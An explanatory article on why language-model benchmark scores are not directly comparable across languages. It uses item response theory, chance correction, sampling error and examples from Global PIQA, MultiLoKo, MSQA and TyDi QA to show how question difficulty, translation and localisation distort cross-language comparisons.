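# Why benchmark scores are not directly comparable across languages

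## What makes two benchmark scores comparable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers usually publish a language model's result as a percentage of correct answers or, for translation, as a number for how closely the output resembles a human translation. Many benchmarks now exist in dozens of languages, and readers naturally compare scores across languages. A model that scores 90% in French and 72% in Lingala may be worse at Lingala, but often nobody has established that the two scores are on the same scale.

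*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday common sense that more than 350 researchers built for over 100 languages. In one part, speakers wrote the questions separately for each language. The best model for Isoko, a language of southern Nigeria, answered 96% of these correctly, while the best model for Lingala, a language of the two Congos, answered 72%. In another part, every language gets translations of the same English questions, and the order reverses, with 60% for Isoko and 92% for Lingala. Command of the language cannot by itself explain both results. *Global PIQA* interprets Lingala's lower score on the locally written questions as a sign of weak cultural knowledge, but also notes that the difficulty of these questions varies substantially between languages.

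Equally good performances can get different scores for several reasons, and a difference in difficulty is only one of them. Guessing may raise scores more on one test, or the sample of questions may be too small. When the model has to write something, the human-written reference texts may differ between languages, and so may the effect of the scoring rule.

### Difficulty, guessing and luck

Item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, separates how able a test-taker is from how hard a question is. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, give the version that allows for guessing:

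P(correct) = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The guessing parameter c is the probability that a model with almost no ability answers the item correctly, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

This example treats 96% and 72% as one model's scores. The locally written questions have two options each, so c is 0.5. If a is 1 and all questions in a language are equally hard, 96% requires θ − b to be about 2.4, and 72% requires about −0.2. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so one cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the model is 2.7 units weaker in Lingala or is equally able but faces Lingala questions that are 2.7 units harder.

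Raw scores are not directly comparable when tests have different numbers of answer options, because the chance level differs. The local questions in *Global PIQA* have two options and the translated ones have four, so guessing scores 50% on the first and 25% on the second. The usual correction is (score − chance)/(1 − chance). It turns Lingala's 72% on the local questions into 44% and Isoko's 60% on the translated ones into 47%, so the lower raw score is the better result. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a paper on multilingual training data, rescales its scores against random guessing so that it can combine tasks with different numbers of options. Chance level does not explain the original 24-point difference, however, because both of those scores come from two-option questions.

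Luck does not explain the gap either. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error of a score p on n right-or-wrong questions is then √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 questions per language, that is 2.0 points for Isoko and 4.5 for Lingala. For a difference between two separate samples, the squared standard errors add up, which gives a standard error of 4.9 points and a 95% interval of roughly 14 to 34 around the gap of 24. A gap of eight points could have been due to chance. Answers also vary from run to run. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such statistics, warns that one model's scores can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

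Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for differences in difficulty. If an author who favors hard questions wrote ten thousand of them in Lingala, a model's score would be very precise, but it still wouldn't be comparable to its score on an easier test in another language.

### Scoring text against a reference

A translation has no single correct answer, so evaluators usually measure how much of a human translation of the same sentence, called the reference, appears in the model's output. A program called a tokeniser first cuts both texts into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. An n-gram is n consecutive tokens, so "the cat" is a 2-gram when the tokens are words.

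Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives a contrived example in which the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the the the cat mat". Precision is the share of the output that matches the reference. The output has "the" three times, but the reference has it only twice, so only two count. With "cat" and "mat", that makes four matches out of five tokens, a precision of 0.8. Recall is the share of the reference that the output recovers, here four of six tokens, or 0.67. Many scores combine the two in their harmonic mean, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.73 here.

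Gibberish can score well when only single words are counted, so evaluators also count longer n-grams. If an output has four word pairs and only "the cat" occurs in the reference, its word-pair precision is 0.25. BLEU, the best-known score of this type, combines the precision of n-grams from one to four tokens long.

At every step, the score can change for reasons unrelated to the model. If the human translator had written "a cat sits on the mat", the same output would have matched three tokens instead of four, and its precision would have been 0.6. Google Cloud notes that choices such as how the tokeniser splits the text also significantly affect the final score. Yet the same page gives a rough guide to BLEU with one set of bands for every language. A score of 40 to 50 means high quality, and 20 to 29 means that the gist is clear but the grammar has significant errors. A reader who applies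 this guide to a system that scores 40 into English and 20 into Turkish will conclude that its Turkish is poor. Microsoft's *What is a BLEU score?* is much stricter and allows comparison only when the test set, language pair and translation engine are the same.

### The same questions or local ones

A parallel test set has the same content in every language, usually through translation. A localised test set has items that people wrote or collected separately for each language or culture. *Global PIQA* contains both kinds, with 103 questions translated from English into 131 language varieties and 100 local questions for each of 136 varieties. The local questions include French ones about taking the metro in Paris and Finnish ones about saunas and reindeer, and it is not known whether the French or the Finnish questions are harder.

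Tests that already exist in a country raise the same problem. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) uses official Danish citizenship tests, Estonian school exams and the Swedish university entrance exam, among others, alongside machine translations of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. Citizenship test writers presumably want prepared applicants to pass, while entrance exam writers want to spread applicants out, so there is no reason to treat 80% on one as equivalent to 80% on the other.

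Translating a benchmark puts the same questions into another language, while localising it changes the questions to suit the place, for example by replacing dollars with kroner or the US Supreme Court with Estonia's. There are good reasons to localise. A question about American law still tests knowledge of American law when translated into Estonian, and *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) argues that even high-quality human translations may be unreliable without localisation. But a question about Estonia's court is a new question with its own difficulty. *Apples to Apples?* (2026), a paper on comparing models across languages, therefore concludes that equal scores on two localised versions of MMLU do not indicate comparable performance, because nobody matched the questions for difficulty.

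Some test-makers try to avoid this problem by using culturally agnostic items, which are questions that people should be able to answer without knowing any particular culture or region. These items still need accurate translation. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, argue that automatic translation cannot guarantee comparable items unless people check the results, and a single wrongly translated option can change a multiple-choice question altogether.

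Psychologists encountered this problem long before language models. Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and equivalence in cross-cultural assessment*, imagine an international geography test with the question "What is the capital of Poland?" The question works well for finding out who knows the capital of Poland, but if it is used to measure knowledge of geography in general, it gives pupils in central Europe an advantage over pupils in Australia. Bias therefore depends on what the scores are used to measure and which groups are compared. A test that is biased between Germans and Japanese may be fine between Germans and Danes.

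### Ranking, unit and zero point

Suppose that two tests do measure the same ability. It still matters how their numbers relate to it, and thermometers are the standard illustration.

A crude thermometer can be a glass tube of liquid with unevenly spaced scratches, numbered from the bottom up. A higher number means only that the temperature is higher. Two such thermometers will rank two rooms in the same order, but a 7 on one need not be a 7 on the other, and the step from 3 to 4 may be a bigger change in temperature than the step from 7 to 8.

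The Celsius and Kelvin scales have the same size of unit, but their zero points are about 273 degrees apart. A room that warms from 10 to 20 °C also warms by 10 kelvins, so changes on the two scales can be compared directly. Comparing readings requires converting one into the other, which is possible only if the offset between the zero points is known. Van de Vijver and Tanzer remark that people rarely know this offset in cross-cultural testing.

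A higher reading reliably means a warmer room only when both thermometers use the same unit and zero point, as two Celsius thermometers do. Celsius and Fahrenheit share neither, so a room at 50 °F is colder than a room at 20 °C despite the higher number. With temperatures, the letter after the number shows which scale is used. Benchmark scores in two languages are both written as percentages, with no label to show whether their scales differ.

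In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens set out which arithmetic each kind of scale permits. A mean requires equal intervals, and "twice as much" requires a true zero. A later version of his classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, lists raw scores, like the hardness of minerals, among the scales that give only a ranking. By that standard most benchmark averages are illegitimate, but Stevens wrote that averaging such numbers often leads to useful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the intervals are. "Twice as good" is harder to defend because a score of zero does not mean zero knowledge. On a two-option test, a model with no knowledge scores about 50%, and a model would need real knowledge to avoid every right answer.

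### Four uses of multilingual scores

People use a table of scores in several languages in at least four ways, which differ in how far the scores need to share a common scale. In the invented table below, the "real level" is the percentage each model would score on a vast pool of questions equally hard in both languages, which no evaluator can observe. Scores are 20 points above the real level in language 1, where the test is easy, and 5 points below it in language 2, where the test is hard.

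| Model | Real level, language 1 | Test score, language 1 | Real level, language 2 | Test score, language 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 75 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 55 | 50 |

**Ranking models within one language** requires the fewest assumptions. Both tests correctly put A ahead of B and B ahead of C. All the models get the same questions and the same scoring rule, so a hard test is hard for all of them. The remaining assumptions are that the test measures what the user cares about and that the gaps between scores exceed the noise.

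Scoring both models on the same questions also reduces the noise. Miller recommends taking the difference between two models question by question, which gives a squared standard error of SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B, where r is the correlation between their scores. For models at 80% and 70% on 100 questions, the 95% margin on the gap is about 12 points without pairing. With pairing and an r of 0.5, it is about 8.5 points, so the ten-point lead is distinguishable from chance. The same method works between languages if the test set is parallel, because each question has a counterpart in the other language, but not if it is localised.

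**Comparing one model across languages** has the strictest requirements, because the scores need both a shared unit and a shared zero point. In the invented table, the units match and there is no noise, but the comparison is still wrong for every model. Each one appears 20 points worse in language 2 when it is actually 5 points better.

*M-GATE* (2026) makes a more modest comparison of this kind. The benchmark translates English text into another language and back, so its judges always compare English with English and the standard stays the same across languages. If a model scores lower through Japanese than through Spanish, its users lose more meaning through Japanese. But part of that loss comes from the distance between the languages and from thinner data, in unknown proportion. *M-GATE* therefore treats the score as a measure of what a user would experience and does not use it to rank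 the model's underlying ability in each language.

**Averaging over languages** falls in between. If the purpose is to rank models that all took the same tests, unequal zero points do no harm, because an easy test raises every model's average equally. Unequal units can change the ranking. Suppose the test in language 2 spreads models out half as widely as the test in language 1. If model X's true ability is 4 points above model Y's in language 1 and 6 points below it in language 2, Y is better by one point on average. On the test scores, the 6-point gap becomes 3, and X comes out half a point ahead. Reading an average as a level of ability still requires a shared zero point.

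The 2,500 grade-school maths questions in MGSM, one of Miller's examples, are 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in German may well fail it in French, so the error calculation for a parallel test like this has to treat the versions of each problem as one cluster.

**Comparing the size of gains** requires a shared unit but not a shared zero. In the table, replacing C with B raises the score by 10 points in both languages, which matches the real improvement. Van de Vijver and Tanzer likewise say that before-and-after changes in people's scores can be compared across cultures even when the scores themselves cannot.

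Percentage scores are awkward for comparing gains across languages because they cannot exceed 100%. In the item response theory formula, with no guessing and the discrimination parameter a set to 1, one extra unit of ability raises a score from 50% to 73%, or from 88% to 95%. The same improvement therefore looks about three times as large in the language where the model started at 50%, and it may have started there only because the questions were harder.

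## Culture-specific question sets differ in difficulty

Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) say in *TyDi QA* that readers cannot compare the benchmark's scores across its 11 languages. For each language, people read the opening words of Wikipedia articles and wrote questions they wanted answered. A Google search then found a Wikipedia article in the same language for each question, and the model has to pick the passage that answers the question or report that none does. The languages therefore differ in their questions, in how much their Wikipedias contain and in how well the annotators worked.

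Clark and colleagues ran a baseline program that always picks the first passage. It uses no knowledge of any language, yet its F1 score is 64.7 in Arabic and 19.4 in Japanese, so differences in language ability cannot explain the 45-point gap.

| Language | Always the first passage | Multilingual BERT | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 64.7 | 81.7 | 85.4 |
| Telugu | 23.3 | 81.3 | 95.0 |
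| Russian | 30.0 | 63.2 | 87.2 |
| English | 32.9 | 62.5 | 69.4 |
| Japanese | 19.4 | 40.6 | 65.1 |

Multilingual BERT, an early language model, scores almost the same in Arabic and Telugu, but it beats a trivial program by 17 points in Arabic and 58 in Telugu. Its English and Russian scores also match, although human annotators score 69 in English and 87 in Russian. The human scores are rough because each one compares one annotator with two others and falls whenever they disagree about a debatable answer.

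### What translated questions leave out

Translating one set of questions would keep the content the same but limit the test to what the original question writers thought to ask. *TyDi QA* includes a Bengali question about the taste of sapodilla, a fruit that English texts seldom mention.

Thellmann and colleagues gave 29 models both translated MMLU questions and tests from Nordic and Baltic countries. They then checked whether a model's translated MMLU score helps predict its score on the local tests, after accounting for its size and its reading comprehension in the language. The MMLU score explains a further 13% of the variation between models on the Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, but no significant further amount on SwedishFacts, a set of questions about Swedish people and events. About 98% of the SwedishFacts questions depend on cultural or regional knowledge,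 compared with 14% in the Swedish exams and 28% in MMLU. SwedishFacts is also the only one of these tests without answer options, which may account for part of the result.

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions about local history, customs, beliefs, expressions and products in 11 languages. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. A test built from English sources would probably contain few of the rest. Localised tests also agree better with human preferences than translated ones do, according to earlier work that Thellmann and colleagues cite.

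### Why local questions are not equally hard

As the item response formula implies, a lower score can come from lower ability or from harder questions. People who write questions separately for each language have no common standard of difficulty, so one cannot assume that the question sets are equally hard.

The obscurity of a question's topic is the easiest cause of unequal difficulty to isolate. For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers wrote 500 questions in each of 31 languages about popular Wikipedia pages, half about the more visited pages and half about the less visited. Eleven models averaged 24% on questions about the more visited pages and 21% on the rest, although the languages and the instructions to the writers were the same.

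The pages came from the 6,000 most visited in each language's Wikipedia. The 6,000th page in English presumably has far more readers than the 6,000th in Khmer, so the same rule may select more obscure topics in a smaller Wikipedia.

A test's difficulty also depends on how much local content it includes. *KMMMU* (2026) is a Korean test that combines questions with images, and some of its questions are about specifically Korean matters. Three of the strongest open models score 11 to 13 points lower on those questions than on the rest, even after an adjustment for the mix of subjects. One model's deficit is concentrated in business, public administration, law and ethics. Every question is in Korean, so the same model would score differently on two Korean tests with different shares of local content.

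Annotators sorted the questions in *MSQA* into three tiers: Easy for common cultural knowledge, Medium for regional detail, and Hard for less visible institutions, history, language and folklore. Eight models averaged 54.7 on Easy and Medium questions together and 38.9 on Hard ones. A model with these averages in every language would score 51.5 in a language where 20% of the questions are Hard and 42.1 in one where 80% are. Chen and colleagues report that the Thai and Portuguese questions tend to be easier, while the Japanese set is harder because it has more questions on deep history and belief systems.

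The 21 models tested average 37 on the Thai questions and 27 on the Japanese ones. For the mix of difficulty tiers alone to produce that gap, the share of Hard questions would have to be about 65 percentage points higher in Japanese. That seems a lot, so other factors probably contribute. For example, Hard questions may be harder in Japanese than in Thai, since different people wrote and labelled them. In that case, correcting for the tier labels would remove only part of the difference in difficulty.

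Difficulty can also depend on the models that test-makers use to select questions. For the grammar task in *M-GATE*, three linguists per language wrote sentences with and without errors, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five language models misjudged it. One Finnish example has the wrong ending on "to Thailand", and three of the five models accepted it. From the sentences that passed review, the developers picked 100 of the hardest in each language, half of them with an error. They did this to keep the strongest models from clustering at the top of the scale.

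This procedure sets a different level of difficulty in each language. A linguist has to search for rare traps in languages where the models are strong, but can use more ordinary errors where they are weak. The selection can therefore shrink or even reverse a real difference in ability between two languages. *M-GATE* tells users to compare grammar scores only within a language, and rejects claims such as "this model understands one language three times better than another". Chen and colleagues used a milder version of the method, in which they tried candidate questions on three models and sent those that the models answered correctly too often back for human review.

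### More data does not separate difficulty from ability

Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Masked Advantage* why adding more models and questions would not show which test is harder. In the simplest item response model, with no guessing and equally informative questions, the predicted chance of a correct answer depends only on θ − b, ability minus difficulty, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged.

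Suppose 80 models take a Thai test and a separately written Swedish one. The Thai answers show which models are stronger at Thai and which Thai questions are harder, and more data makes these comparisons more precise. But if every model's Thai ability and every Thai question's difficulty were two units higher, the formula would predict the same answers. The Swedish results cannot show which set of values is right, because the two tests have no questions in common.

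Statisticians usually fix the constant by setting the average difficulty to zero. That is harmless within one test. But an analyst who does this separately for Thai and Swedish and then compares the abilities has assumed that the two tests are equally hard, which is the point in dispute. Chen and colleagues suggest that future versions of their benchmark could use item response theory to estimate difficulty. This would improve the tiers within each language but would not put the languages on one scale.

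Zhang and colleagues get around the problem by asking the same questions in two languages. The log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, equals θ − b in this model. For one question in Telugu and English, the difficulty cancels out:

(θ_Telugu − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_Telugu − θ_English

For the difficulty b to cancel, translation must leave it unchanged, which it does only approximately. Dhar and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the same translated maths problems in several languages, and the difficulty rankings correlated at 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Localised questions have no common b to cancel.

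### How much the choice of questions changes the scores

*MultiLoKo* makes it possible to measure directly how much a language's score depends on where the questions come from. Annotators rated how local each Wikipedia passage was, from 1 for a topic specific to the language, such as a singer unknown outside Sweden, to 5 for a topic like YouTube. Passages rated above 3 were excluded. Native speakers then wrote challenging questions with a single short answer, other annotators reviewed them, and two more people answered each question as a check. Translators also put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other languages' questions into English.

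A model gets a point only if its answer exactly matches a listed answer, ignoring details such as capital letters and punctuation. Even this rule can affect languages differently. Hupkes and Bogoychev noticed suspiciously low scores in some languages and found that their program did not remove Urdu punctuation, an error that particularly affected GPT-4o and Gemini.

The locality effect is a model's score on local questions minus its score on questions translated from English. If a model scores 40% on local Thai questions and 30% on English questions translated into Thai, the effect is +10 points, and a translated test would have made the model look worse at Thai. A negative effect means the model scores higher on the translated questions.

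| Model | Average score on local questions | Gap between best and worst language | Average locality effect | Range of locality effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | +0.4 | −21 to +15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | +0.6 | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | +0.4 | −22 to +14 |

The averages are close to zero because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. With 250 questions in each set, sampling error is about eight points either way for a typical language, so the largest effects are unlikely to be noise. Opposite effects also add up in comparisons between two languages. For Gemini, replacing translated questions with local ones changes the gap between the languages at the two ends of the range by 36 points, which is more than the gap between its best and worst languages on the local questions.

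The order of the languages also changes. The rank correlation between the two orders ranges from 0.45 to 0.88 across models, where 1 would mean an identical order, and is 0.54 for Gemini. A developer who uses these scores to decide which language needs work could therefore choose a different one with each set of questions. But the ranking of the eleven models by their average score across languages stays the same.

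The locality effect can reflect a model's knowledge as well as the difficulty of the questions. A model may do badly on local Thai questions because they are harder, or because it knows less about Thailand than about the topics that English speakers read about. The Tagalog result is easier to interpret as a difference in difficulty. Tagalog has the second-highest average score of all 31 languages on the local questions, ahead of most languages with far more text for models to learn from. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog question writers asked less complex questions, but they have not analysed the questions in detail.

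### What low scores in low-resource languages show

On many localised tests, however, models score lower in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In *MultiLoKo*, French, English and Spanish are among the highest-scoring languages, and Farsi, Khmer and Malay are among the lowest. Unequal difficulty alone does not obviously explain this pattern.

Tests with shared questions also suggest that the weakness is real. Zhang and colleagues compared English with 13 other languages on culturally agnostic questions. Based on their average results, a model that answers 70% correctly in English would answer about 58% correctly in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese or French, and 41% in Telugu or Nepali. The translation task in *M-GATE* uses the same English sentences for every language, and its scores correlate at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, a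 large public archive of web pages. This weakness probably lowers localised scores at least somewhat.

The pattern is much less reliable for individual languages. Tagalog makes up about 0.01% of Common Crawl but comes second in *MultiLoKo*. Japanese has about 15 times Thai's share, but 20 of the 21 models in *MSQA* score lower in Japanese than in Thai. The exception, Claude Opus 4.7, declined to answer unusually often. The 20 results aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 83 Japanese and 95 Thai questions. For the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap is 18 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32. *Global PIQA*'s Isoko and Lingala results show that a language's position can reverse when the questions change.

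Averages over many languages are safer than comparisons between two, because lenient question writers in some languages and demanding ones in others will tend to cancel out. But this works only if difficulty is unrelated to a language's resources, and there are reasons to think it is related. In *TyDi QA*, the average Swahili article is about a sixth the size of the average English one, and only 24% of the Swahili questions have an answer in the article, compared with 50% in English. Selecting questions that current models get wrong may have the opposite effect, making tests easier in the languages where models are weakest. Localised scores are therefore a poor guide to how much worse models do in low-resource languages. They do support the general claim that models do worse, mainly because scores on shared questions show the same pattern.

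A low score may reflect a real weakness other than a lack of local knowledge. Zhang and colleagues also asked questions about local culture in both English and the local language. After they subtracted the model's general disadvantage in the local language, asking in that language helped in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Asking in Nepali may therefore help a model retrieve a fact about Nepal, but the model may still score lower in Nepali than in English because it processes Nepali less well.

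Hupkes and Bogoychev tried to separate these explanations by asking their local questions again in English. The two rankings of languages correlate at 0.79, and only a handful of languages moved by more than a few places, which suggests that poor command of the local languages didn't cause most of the differences. Bengali rose from 26th to 4th and Hindi from 14th to 5th, so weak command of these two languages probably explains much of their original positions. Russian fell from 7th to 21st. The comparison is imperfect because some knowledge is easier to retrieve in the local language. Gemini, for instance, scored about six points higher in the local languages than in English.

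For most languages, the content of the questions seems to matter more than the language they are asked in. A low score on questions about Cambodia could still mean either that the authors chose facts few Cambodians know or that the models fail on questions about facts that most Cambodians know. Only the second is a failing of the models, and telling the two apart requires information about how well people in Cambodia can answer the questions.

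## The same questions translated into every language

Asking the same questions in every language is meant to keep the difficulty equal. But translation may change a question, and a question that made sense in English may be a poor test of what a Thai speaker needs from a model.

*Global PIQA* has both translated and local questions in most of its languages, so researchers can compare the two approaches. For the local part, native speakers, many of them language-technology researchers, wrote questions that an average speaker of their language should be able to answer. The organisers encouraged them to draw on local food, customs and folklore, and about 60% of the final questions are specific to a culture. For the translated part, two English speakers wrote 109 questions on topics such as the properties of objects, the order of events and simple counting, with as few cultural references as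 possible. Google's Gemini models translated them, and at least one native speaker of each language corrected or approved every translation.

The question format also had to work in every language. Many local items give the start of a sentence and ask for the right ending. A sentence can stop just before the verb in Japanese, where the verb comes last, but not in Hawaiian, where it comes first. The translated part therefore uses only complete questions, each with four possible answers.

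### Results by region

The strongest open-weight model in *Global PIQA*, meaning one that anyone can download, is Google's Gemma 4 31B. The local questions were harder for this model than the translated ones, even though its average score on them was higher (84.9% compared with 82.4%). This is because guessing would score 50% on the local questions but only 25% on the translated ones. Corrected for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the averages are 0.70 on the local questions and 0.77 on the translated ones.

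On the translated questions, Gemma averages 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African languages, or 0.84 and 0.47 after the correction. It averages 91.0% in high-resource languages and 75.0% in low-resource ones. The closed models show similar patterns. Because the questions are the same in every language, these gaps are better evidence of a real weakness than gaps on local questions would be.

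Scores vary widely around the African average, though. In all but six of the 131 translated versions, the best model reaches at least 90%. The exceptions are Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo in Nigeria, Bambara in Mali and Buryat in Russia. The best score is 99% for Hausa, 98% for Swahili and 97% for Kinyarwanda, so the African average is a poor guide to how well at least the best models do in these languages.

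In most of the other languages, the best scores leave little or no room for improvement. They reach 98% in Italian, 99% in Thai and 100% in Turkish, and with 103 questions those differences amount to one or two answers.

### What the Lingala and Ekpeye scores can show

The best scores in Lingala are 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones, with standard errors of 2.7 and 4.5 points. The 20-point drop therefore has a standard error of 5.2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 30 points.

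| Language | Translated score | Corrected for chance | Local score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 0.89 | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 0.11 | 65% | 0.30 |

After correcting for chance, Lingala's drop is larger, from 0.89 to 0.44. The correction also increases the sampling error, since it divides by 0.75 for the translated questions and by 0.5 for the local ones. The corrected difference of 0.45 has a margin of error of about 0.19, so sampling error still cannot explain it.

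Ekpeye seems to show the reverse, with a local score almost twice its translated one. Corrected for chance, the difference is only 0.19, with a margin of 0.22, so luck could explain it. Elsewhere, *Global PIQA* lists the two scores as 32% and 70%, which would make the corrected difference 0.31, more than luck would normally produce.

Both Ekpeye scores overstate the models' ability, because each is the best result among many. If ten models all guessed, the top score would typically be about 32% on the translated questions and 58% on the local ones. Ekpeye scores on the translated questions are published for six of the seven closed models. They range from 18% to 33% and average 26%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. If a model cannot read the questions, its answers don't show what it knows about Ekpeye culture, so comparing the two parts means little.

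For Lingala the difference is real, but its cause is unclear. The item response model without guessing shows why. Let k be the model's advantage on Lingala-speaking life over the everyday physics and counting in the translated questions, with a negative k if it knows local life less well. The log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b_translated on a translated question and θ + k − b_local on a local one. Subtracting the translated from the local gives

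k − (b_local − b_translated)

Having both kinds of question is useful because the model's general ability in Lingala, θ, cancels out. But the lower local score could come from weak cultural knowledge, which makes k negative, or from harder local questions, which make b_local larger.

Isoko's results suggest that the difficulty of the questions matters a good deal. The best score is 96% on the local Isoko questions but only 60% on the translated ones. Models therefore seem to have a weak command of the language, and they presumably don't know more about life in Isoko-speaking towns than about the hot water and heavy objects in the translated questions. The local score is most likely high because the local questions are easy. In Sundanese, a language of Java, the best local score is only 70%, although just 6% of the questions are specific to a culture. In Modern Standard Arabic, all of the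 questions are culturally specific, and the best score is 96%.

The writers also worked in different ways. One Lingala team concentrated on rural life in Central Africa, including cassava preparation, termite cooking and river transport. One of the two Estonian teams tried its questions on six language models and dropped or rewrote any that all six answered correctly. Native speakers of 12 varieties answered local questions without seeing the key, or independently labelled the answers, and were 91% to 100% accurate. *Global PIQA* has no such figure for Lingala or Ekpeye. The model's 72% in Lingala would be a clear failing if native speakers scored 95%, but not if they scored 75%.

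### When a language lacks the words

Some questions cannot stay the same in every language. One of the original English questions involved the difference between melting sugar and dissolving it, and at least 25 of the language varieties use a single verb for both. If one option says the sugar melts and another says it dissolves, speakers of those languages read the same answer twice. The developers dropped this question and five other ambiguous ones from every language, leaving 103 of the 109 questions.

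Ekpeye has no terms for north, south, east and west, so the developers dropped two questions from the Ekpeye version only. That version has 101 questions instead of 103 and is no longer strictly the same test. The effect is small, since two questions out of 103 can change a score by at most about two points.

Translators were able to keep other questions by using borrowed words. The Urhobo translator explained that the language has only three colour words, for red, white and black, and adapted loanwords for blue and yellow. A model that knows English may recognise a borrowed colour word more easily than a native one, so the Urhobo version could be easier in this respect than a version that uses only native words.

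Dropping a question from every language version keeps the test parallel, but the test then covers only what all of its languages can express. Adding languages makes this problem worse. A test in only French and Italian can keep many distinctions that a test in 131 language varieties would have to drop.

### Translation errors and unnatural wording

Many translation failures are ordinary mistakes. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) collects examples from translations of GSM8K, a set of English grade-school maths problems. In a Danish version, a boy who lived 2 miles from school now lives 3 km away. Kilometres sound more natural in Danish, but the answer key is still based on the number 2. In an Estonian version, a department store hires 60 people to play ghosts or goblins in its Santa village, because the translator chose the wrong word for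 elves.

Some of these mistakes matter more than others. The Danish change can make a correct calculation count as wrong, but a model can still do the sum in the Estonian version, where Santa employs ghosts. A Romanian version replaces pounds with kilograms in a problem about the price of nuts. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* treats this as invalidating the original calculation, but the answer may not change if every pound becomes a kilogram and the numbers stay the same.

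Garbled questions make a language look harder and narrow the gap between strong and weak models. Suppose a share e of the questions in one language are so garbled that every model has to guess. A model that would otherwise score p then scores (1 − e)p + e·c, where c is the chance level, so it loses e(p − c). If 10% of the questions on a four-option test are garbled, a model that would otherwise score 90% loses 6.5 points, and one that would score 50% loses 2.5. If the answer key is wrong and models get no credit on those questions, the losses rise to 9 and 5 points.

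A translation can also give the answer away. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how this happens when a program translates the question and answer options separately. If a Spanish question ends with "una", the feminine form of "a", and only one of the four options is a feminine noun, a model can pick that option from grammar alone. The paper found errors from separate translation in existing versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most plausible continuation of a story.

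When Gemini translated a question together with its options, it sometimes corrected the wrong answers. *Global PIQA* therefore translated each part separately and relied on native speakers to fix mismatches in grammatical gender and in the way numbers were written. These corrections changed about 25 characters per question on average, but 274 in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo. The best models also have some of their lowest scores in these three languages, which makes sense if Gemini and its rivals handle them poorly. Because the corrections were so extensive, the test in these languages also depends heavily on how well a few speakers rewrote the text.

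Sometimes the fault is in the English original. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) changed 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%) in the maths test MGSM. One was wrong, and others were ambiguous, such as a question that asks how long something takes without saying that the answer should be in minutes. Ambiguous questions distort the comparison only if models misread them more often in some languages than in others. If models tend to answer in minutes in one language and in hours in another, these questions could in principle create a gap of up to nine points.

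Even a correct translation can sound unnatural, because translated sentences tend to keep patterns of the source language, an effect linguists call translationese. Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, warn that this can make a test too easy, because questions translated from English may keep English patterns that favor a model trained mostly on English. Translation mistakes usually lower scores, but translationese may raise them, so a poor translation does not necessarily make a model look worse.

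How much this matters in practice depends on the task. Choenni and colleagues machine-translated four tests into 198 languages and, where human translations existed, found negligible differences between the machine and human versions. But on *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev found that all of their models scored lower on average with machine translation than with human translation. In Choenni's tests, a model has to judge, for example, whether two sentences mean the same or which ending suits a story, and it can often do this from the gist. *MultiLoKo* requires an exact match, so one badly translated name can make an answer count as wrong. This may explain the disagreement, although the two studies also used different models.

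*MultiLoKo* found that replacing human translations with machine translations hardly changed the ranking of models (a correlation of 0.97) but changed the ranking of languages more (0.88). Machine translation may be good enough for choosing a model but still mislead a developer about which languages need improvement.

Translation quality often varies within a single benchmark as well. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) is a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Professionals edited or produced the translations in 14 of them, a wider community contributed in 11, and 16 have machine translations. If a model does worse in a machine-translated language than in one that professionals worked on, the translation may be part of the reason.

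### Whose facts the questions test

Even a perfectly translated question can require knowledge of a particular culture. Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 MMLU questions, 50 from each of its 57 subjects, with at least three people per question. The annotators marked a question as culturally sensitive if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. By majority vote, 28% of the questions were marked as culturally sensitive.

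Of the questions that require regional knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. Of those that require knowledge of Western culture, 73.9% are about the United States. In one whole subject, Moral Scenarios, models have to judge actions by US moral standards.

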